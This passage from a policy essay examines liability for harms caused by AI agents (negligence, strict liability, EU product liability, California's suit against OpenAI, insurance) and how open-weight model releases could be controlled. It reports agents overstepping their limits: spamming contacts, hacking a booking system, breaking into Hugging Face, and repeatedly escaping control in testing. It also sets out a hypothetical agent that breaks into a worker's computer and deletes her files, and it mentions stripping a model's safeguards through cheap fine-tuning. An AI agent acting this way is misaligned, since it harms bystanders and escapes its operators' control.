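The best-known accident involved Chris Boyd of North Carolina, who was using OpenClaw in late January 2026 to email himself a daily news digest. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), after he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines, and that the project was "meant for tech savvy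 people that know what they are doing". But Boyd is a software engineer who later wrote his own security patches for the program.

The report does not explain what triggered the agent's behavior. Boyd could have withheld access to iMessage, but he would have lost the feature he wanted. A model provider might have noticed an odd burst of requests, but it would have had to guess that Boyd didn't want them. A cap on messages per hour, which the maintainers could have written once, would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

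In most of these cases the operator made the final mistake, but someone else could have prevented it more easily. That weakens the case for making operators bear the whole loss.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, a person pays for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. To win a negligence claim against the user, the person who lost their place would have to show that a careful user would have foreseen something like this or limited what the agent could do. To win against a developer, they would have to show that its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards were at fault.

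Proving carelessness is difficult while the industry has few settled standards of care, but courts can sometimes infer it from the event itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may not need to examine its software to find fault.

Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm even if they took care to prevent it. The owner of a farm animal that wanders onto a neighbour's land often has to pay for the damage, however good the fence was. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay written soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, proposes a similar rule for whoever deploys a model. Google would be liable for what Moonshot's Kimi does when Google runs it on its own hardware, and so would a private person who runs DeepSeek at home for what that model does. The essay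 argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that strict liability also avoids the paper-trail problem, in which a company's own safety tests help people sue it. The company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has good reason to look for dangers.

The essay would go further and make operators criminally liable. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. Other commenters objected that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills but should not be treated as if they had bitten the victim. They also noted that a company would usually be fined while an individual might go to prison. The author agreed that the law should be more lenient with individuals.

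Civil strict liability is easier to defend, but its justification, that the operator is best able to prevent the harm, applies poorly to people who run agents at home. OpenAI could prevent its agents' misconduct better than anyone else, whereas Tom cannot repair the Gateway. Strict liability might still persuade him to choose a safer framework, or to decide an agent isn't worth the risk, but only if he knows about the rule and has something to lose.

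Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence liability to improve testing and controls anyway, as it has in computer security.

### Product liability in Europe

Product liability puts the cost on the maker. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It makes software a product, whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. Source code alone counts as information and is not covered, though a program can cause damage when it runs.

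An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Several of the directive's recitals matter for agents:

- A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a statement that an agent is for experts would not be a complete defence. Courts do consider which users a product is meant for.
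- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
- A manufacturer that can still update its product may be liable for failing to supply a necessary security fix, but not if the owner fails to install one.
- If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove a defect or its effect, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.
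- A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time.

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes data used even partly for professional purposes, and does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. A family could claim the cost of recovering photos that a defective agent deleted, but a person whose agent emptied their bank account could not claim the lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

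The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers make and supply "outside the course of a commercial activity". As under the AI Act, posting a program in an open repository is not commercial in itself, but charging for it or, with a few exceptions, using personal data is. The directive adds that contributing code to such a project does not trigger liability, and that supply by a non-profit is normally non-commercial.

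Maya, who publishes her agent framework on GitHub and sells nothing, is therefore exempt. Steinberger was probably exempt too when he ran OpenClaw alone. He was losing up to $10,000 a month on it, according to Fortune (2026), although this does not prove the project was non-commercial, since many start-ups lose money. OpenClaw's foundation benefits from the general rule for non-profits but could lose the exemption for anything it sells. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the European Commission counts paid enterprise editions as commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act. That guidance does not bind a court in a liability case, but the two laws use similar language.

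A company that publishes model weights to win customers is probably acting commercially under the directive, as under the AI Act. Its model may not count as open source anyway, because the directive describes open-source software as having source code that is openly shared and that users may freely change and redistribute.

Customers of commercial products still have a claim under the exemption. If Harbour, the hosting company, builds Maya's framework into a product, Harbour is liable for defects in her code and Maya is not. This places liability on the party better able to pay and gives Harbour a reason to check the code it uses. But if Tom downloads the framework directly from Maya, nobody is liable to him as a manufacturer for its defects.

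The Commission also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have made it more urgent to settle who is responsible for harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive probably does not cover such harm, because a model still in testing has not reached the market.

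### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards while experimenting and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored signs that agents had escaped.

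OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment and ran the agents, so it cannot easily blame a part that somebody else supplied, as each defendant can in most disputes over open-source agents. The case should therefore test how much care the law requires of a company that controls nearly everything. It will be less useful for deciding how Maya, Tom and a model's developer should share a loss.

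The case also does not test strict liability. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and that the company deceived the public about safety. A court could accept these arguments without deciding whether an operator who knew of no danger would be liable. Florida's suit over ChatGPT comes closer because its claims include strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026), but it concerns a product OpenAI had released to the public.

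California seeks $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, and the other remedies could cost far more. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, and repay money that people and organisations lost.

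### Whether insurers will pay

A liability rule compensates victims only if the person liable has money or insurance. Many American business policies used not to mention AI, so a business could argue that they covered AI-related claims. Insurers are now adding exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the American market. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

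By 31 July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These are regulatory filings, so they show what insurers may use, not how many customers have the clause. When the same office addressed cyber risks, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent for generative AI from insurers that states have licensed in the ordinary way.

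Insurers reasonably worry that one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little history from which to set a price (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A flaw in a popular agent framework could have the same effect. But the AI exclusions are worded so broadly that a builder who used AI for a single estimate might lose cover for a later accident on that job. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in an interview of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). All this concerns businesses, and Tom's household policy may be different.

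### A large loss and an operator with no money

Suppose Leo lives in the EU and has no savings or insurance. He runs Maya's framework at home with an open-weight model that a large company published to attract customers. He asks his agent to get him a ticket to a sold-out concert. The agent breaks into the home computer of Nora, who works for the ticket company, and deletes her family photos. It then uses her password to enter the company's system and corrupts the records. The company loses €2 million, and Nora pays €5,000 to recover her photos. Investigators trace the attack to Leo.

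| Rule | Who is liable | The company's €2 million | Nora's €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Leo if he was careless, and Maya or the model's developer if either owed the victims care and failed to take it | Leo cannot pay, so the company needs a successful claim against the developer | The same |
| Strict liability for operators | Leo, however careful he was | Leo cannot pay | Leo cannot pay |
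| EU product liability | The model's developer, if the model was defective and caused the damage; Maya is exempt | Not covered | The developer pays if Nora wins |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Leo, with his insurer paying | The insurer pays up to the policy's limit, if Leo bought one | The same |

Maya's licence disclaims liability, but the disclaimer may not bind the ticket company or Nora, because neither of them accepted it. They would still have to persuade a court that Maya, a volunteer, owed them a duty of care. Even if they succeeded, Maya could not pay €2 million either. The model's developer could pay, but it would argue that the fault lay in the framework or in the permissions Leo granted.

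Strict liability makes the case against Leo easier to win but does not increase what the victims collect. It may not deter him much either, since he has little to lose. The company bears the whole loss unless it wins against the developer or has its own insurance. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent. These schemes would apply only to the kinds of damage the directive covers, so they could help Nora but not the company.

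Compulsory insurance, which a commenter on the no-fault essay suggested by analogy with cars, could fill the gap. An insurer would have to be willing to sell Leo a policy, and there would have to be a way to find people who run agents without one. Police can check a car's number plate, but nobody can see Leo's agent until it connects to something. A large platform could ask for proof of insurance when an agent connects openly, but that would have missed Leo's agent, which used Nora's password.

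If Leo had rented the same agent from Harbour, the victims could pursue a business with revenue and perhaps insurance. Under strict liability, Harbour would probably count as the operator and owe damages to both the company and Nora. It would have to charge its 20,000 customers enough to cover such losses. Leo's copy is free, so people with little money have a reason to choose the version that leaves victims least likely to recover anything.

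## What release controls would cost open source, and whether they could be enforced

A legislature that cannot make people like Leo pay for the harm their agents cause may control the release of code and models instead. The burden on open source would depend partly on how carefully the legislature drafts the law, as a dispute over California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) shows.

### A licence the author must revoke

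California enacted SB 942 in 2024 to help people recognise AI-generated pictures, video and sound. Companies with widely used generators must put a hidden mark in what their systems produce. Their licences must require licensees to keep the marking feature. A company that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The duty to revoke licences suits a company whose customers sign contracts, but open-source licences let people change anything and are normally permanent. If a hobbyist downloads an open image model and deletes the code that adds the mark, the law requires the developer to revoke a licence that gives it no power to do so. Revoking the licence would not delete the hobbyist's copy either. The developer could release its next model under a revocable licence, but every business that built on that model would then depend on the developer's continued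 permission.

In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model publisher Black Forest Labs in a letter asking legislators to fix the duty to revoke licences, which remained in SB 1000, a bill to amend the act. The coalition argued that the duty was unnecessary because the law already covers developers who modify a system and deploy it. It pointed to the EU's code of practice on AI transparency, under which open-source developers need only describe good practice to downstream users in their documentation. California would lose little by requiring only such a notice, because someone determined to remove the mark would be willing to ignore a revoked licence too.

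Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reported in September that open-source developers had secured changes in recent debates over Californian laws without abandoning the laws' safety goals. One of these laws was the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but many versions of Linux have no central accounts and are maintained by small teams or volunteers. The act also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to somebody else's system.

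Legislators revised the act to cover finished operating systems and consumer applications, but not their components. They also excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

In both disputes, the burden came mostly from how the law was drafted. The drafters had assumed that one company controls a product and everyone who uses it. They could achieve most of the law's aim by moving the duty to people who have that control. Even so, volunteers depend on someone noticing the mistake in time. Slater points out that correcting these mistakes took technical and legal expertise, which few small projects have.

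A rule meant to keep a dangerous model away from strangers would require the developer to check who each recipient is and forbid recipients to pass the weights on. According to an essay in Just Security, such checks would destroy the core of open access. Better drafting cannot solve this problem, because the rule would prevent publishers from giving copies to strangers, which is the purpose of open-source publishing.

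### What open source is worth

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of what open-source software is worth. The researchers used scans of companies' code and websites to find widely used programs, and estimated the cost of paying programmers to write them again. Writing each program once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a program had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

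The larger figure assumes that companies would not cooperate. Suppose 1,000 companies use a free program that would cost $1 million to rewrite. By this method, the program is worth $1 billion. But if it disappeared, one company would probably write a replacement and sell it to the rest, perhaps for $20,000 each, for a total of around $20 million. The estimate also leaves out some benefits, such as what students learn from reading the code.

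The figure should not be applied to model weights, because a model is often easier to replace than an open-source library. Thousands of programs may contain the same library, so replacing it can take years. When Anthropic raised prices for OpenClaw users, those users could switch to another model by changing a few lines of settings.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Closed models received about 80% of the use, although open ones were much cheaper. The paper estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching whenever an open model performed at least as well. Customers have mostly not made this saving, so the figure does not measure what they already gain from open models. The estimate also relies on test scores, and customers may have good reasons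 to pay more, such as reliability or a contract that holds the supplier responsible for failures.

The R Street Institute, which opposes restrictions, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within one percentage point of leading American models on one test, at about a fifth of the price. The gap can be larger in practical use.

Other benefits are harder to express in money. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in after closed models had refused the work. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the model helped the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This account comes from a single company whose business is hosting open models.

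None of these estimates measures what most proposed release rules would cost, because those rules would not restrict ordinary software or weaker models. Users would lose only the advantage of the blocked model over the best one still allowed. That loss may be close to nothing for a business that uses a model to sort invoices, but it could be large for a security team whose attackers already have the newest model.

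### What a ban would have to cover

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. A "ban" can mean quite different rules. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) discusses options for Chinese models including emergency economic powers, a ban on government use, disclosure requirements and informal pressure on companies.

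According to Uren, officials also threatened to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to listed organisations. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get American technology, but it would not by itself stop an American from downloading Kimi K3.

A ban meant to keep a model out of people's hands would need rules at several points, each with its own gaps:

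| Where the rule applies | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Developers in the country | Models from foreign developers |
| Download sites | Companies such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Foreign sites and direct file-sharing |
| Rented servers | Cloud companies | Foreign clouds and privately owned machines |
| Use at work | Businesses and public agencies | Criminals, home users and staff who hide what they use |
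| Altered versions | Anyone who fine-tunes and republishes the model | Versions with a new name and no stated origin |

The last row would cause the most work, because an agency would have to decide how much somebody must change a model before the ban no longer applies. Anyone could evade the ban in an afternoon if a little fine-tuning were enough, but if the ban covered every modified version, the agency would need a reliable way to tell from a model's weights which model it was derived from.

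A rule on business use would be the easiest to enforce, because companies have auditors and lawyers, but it would do the least to prevent attacks. The American Action Forum notes that American businesses, researchers and government bodies increasingly build on open models, and the Atlantic Council warns that barring Chinese models could weaken American competition. Its advice is to "regulate conduct, not code". Rules for download sites and cloud companies would hinder more attackers, but a gang with its own servers and a copy of the model would keep using it. Any ban on publication or downloading in the United States would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment.

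### What American export rules leave out

American export rules generally don't apply to material that anyone can freely obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) kept to that approach, adding controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but not on published weights. In principle, a company could therefore need a licence to send a model privately to a foreign customer, but not to publish the same model online. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in 2026 that the bureau planned to formally rescind the framework by the end of the fiscal year in September.

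The government has found it easier to act against models that nobody can download. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials could do this with one letter because one company held all the copies.

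The legal basis was doubtful. Tech Policy Press explains that export law is written for items that move from one country to another, but the weights of a hosted model stay on American servers and users abroad only get access to them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the Commerce Department has said that potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it. The department might have avoided this problem by adding the models themselves to its list of controlled items. Downloading weights abroad is much more like an ordinary export, but the exemption for published material covers it.

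The department lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) cites the reversal as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while customers can get comparable abilities elsewhere. Open models make that problem permanent, because a government cannot later persuade everyone who has a copy to stop supplying it.

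Congress could end the exemption for published weights, but this would help only with models not yet released. For models already released, Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is computing power, since weights do nothing until someone runs them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting chips through the cloud a "path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot legally buy them. A bill before Congress would clarify that some foreign remote access to American chips falls under export law, and cloud companies would have to learn more about their customers.

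Customer checks could obstruct a foreign gang that wanted to run hundreds of copies of Kimi K3, but they would not affect the use of a model small enough to run on a home computer. The existing limits on chips can also be evaded. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months.

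### What Beijing may do

Because the strongest open models are Chinese, officials in Beijing can do more to restrict their release than officials in Washington. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasons that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. In July, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster disagrees, because Xi called for "security and controllability" in the same speech. He thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

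Open release has benefited China. Webster notes that it attracts investors and talent, puts Chinese technology into foreign products, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) add that it makes up for China's shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. The best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a revolt would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end the policy.

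Officials were considering limits before Xi spoke. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. By August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards three tiers, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones.

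On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The state-run Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. Companies could export technologies in a lower, restricted category if they followed the rules. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for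 finding security flaws.

Beijing's draft is almost the reverse of Washington's June order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models with restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not foreign access through an API, website or app. A Chinese company could keep selling foreigners access to its model while the government limited who received the model itself. This distinction is more practical than Washington's because the company can still cut off a customer who misuses the service.

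The draft is less clear about new open models. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and it promises simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology. That promise suggests that a developer might need a licence to publish a new model, even though nobody would need one to pass on a model that is already public. Developers kept releasing models while the draft was pending. GLM-5.3's weights became public, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, before the public comment period ended on the 15th.

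### The countries that depend on these models

Vivek Chilukuri wrote *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* for CNAS shortly after the draft came out. He sees a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights and considers what it means for foreign governments and companies. Ten months earlier, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the support was not guaranteed to continue.

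A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it even if Beijing stopped open releases, but it would not get the next version or Moonshot's fixes. This might not matter for years to a ministry that uses a model to translate letters, but a national cybersecurity agency would notice much sooner because closed models would keep improving.

Such countries also use more than the weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that Chinese companies give the model away and sell the products around it, and compares this approach to Huawei's in telecoms. If a government runs a free Chinese model in a Chinese company's data centre, that company can raise prices or stop serving it, much as Anthropic did with OpenClaw users.

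Another Just Security essay argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and that ending American open-weight development would push them towards Chinese models. If the United States and China both closed their best models, the rest of the world would have to rent access to them or use older ones.

### Whether restriction could reduce safety

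Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may make AI less safe. His argument has four steps:

1. Most countries cannot train advanced models. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs.
2. If they lose access to open weights, people will still want capable models. They will turn to foreign cloud services, informal channels or suppliers outside Western regulation.
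3. Regulators can see less of what happens there, so risk moves without necessarily shrinking.
4. Restriction also leaves closed models open to tampering. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

As evidence that restrictions move demand elsewhere, Gomes cites the chip smugglers and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people evade rules. But many public AI tools are hosted services that their owners can monitor, so the survey does not show that people move somewhere less visible when they lose access to weights. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is already unmonitored. The experiment is also weaker support than it looks, because OpenAI can inspect customers' fine-tuning data or withdraw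 the service, and nobody can do either for a downloaded model.

The argument is stronger for honest institutions. A Brazilian hospital that can no longer get a good open model may send patients' records to a foreign company, and the hospital's regulator may then find it harder to check what happens to those records.

Gomes would allow wide release and put the safeguards in the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear material. He acknowledges that existing chips and civil liberties are obstacles. Smuggling also makes his plan harder to carry out, because the plan depends on knowing where the chips are. If every powerful chip had to report its work or block unapproved models, self-hosting would lose much of the independence people value.

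Supporters of restriction can accept that most controls will eventually fail and still want the delay they provide. In the earlier invented example, a two-month delay could give defenders time to finish their repairs, and a leak after that would do little damage.

Delaying a release helps defenders only if the delay applies to the strongest model that attackers could otherwise get. At present, a rule that bound only American developers would mostly delay models weaker than the Chinese ones, which attackers could use right away. A Chinese security review could give defenders more time even if every reviewed model was eventually released, particularly if defenders could use the model during the review, as Z.ai's security partners did with GLM-5.3.
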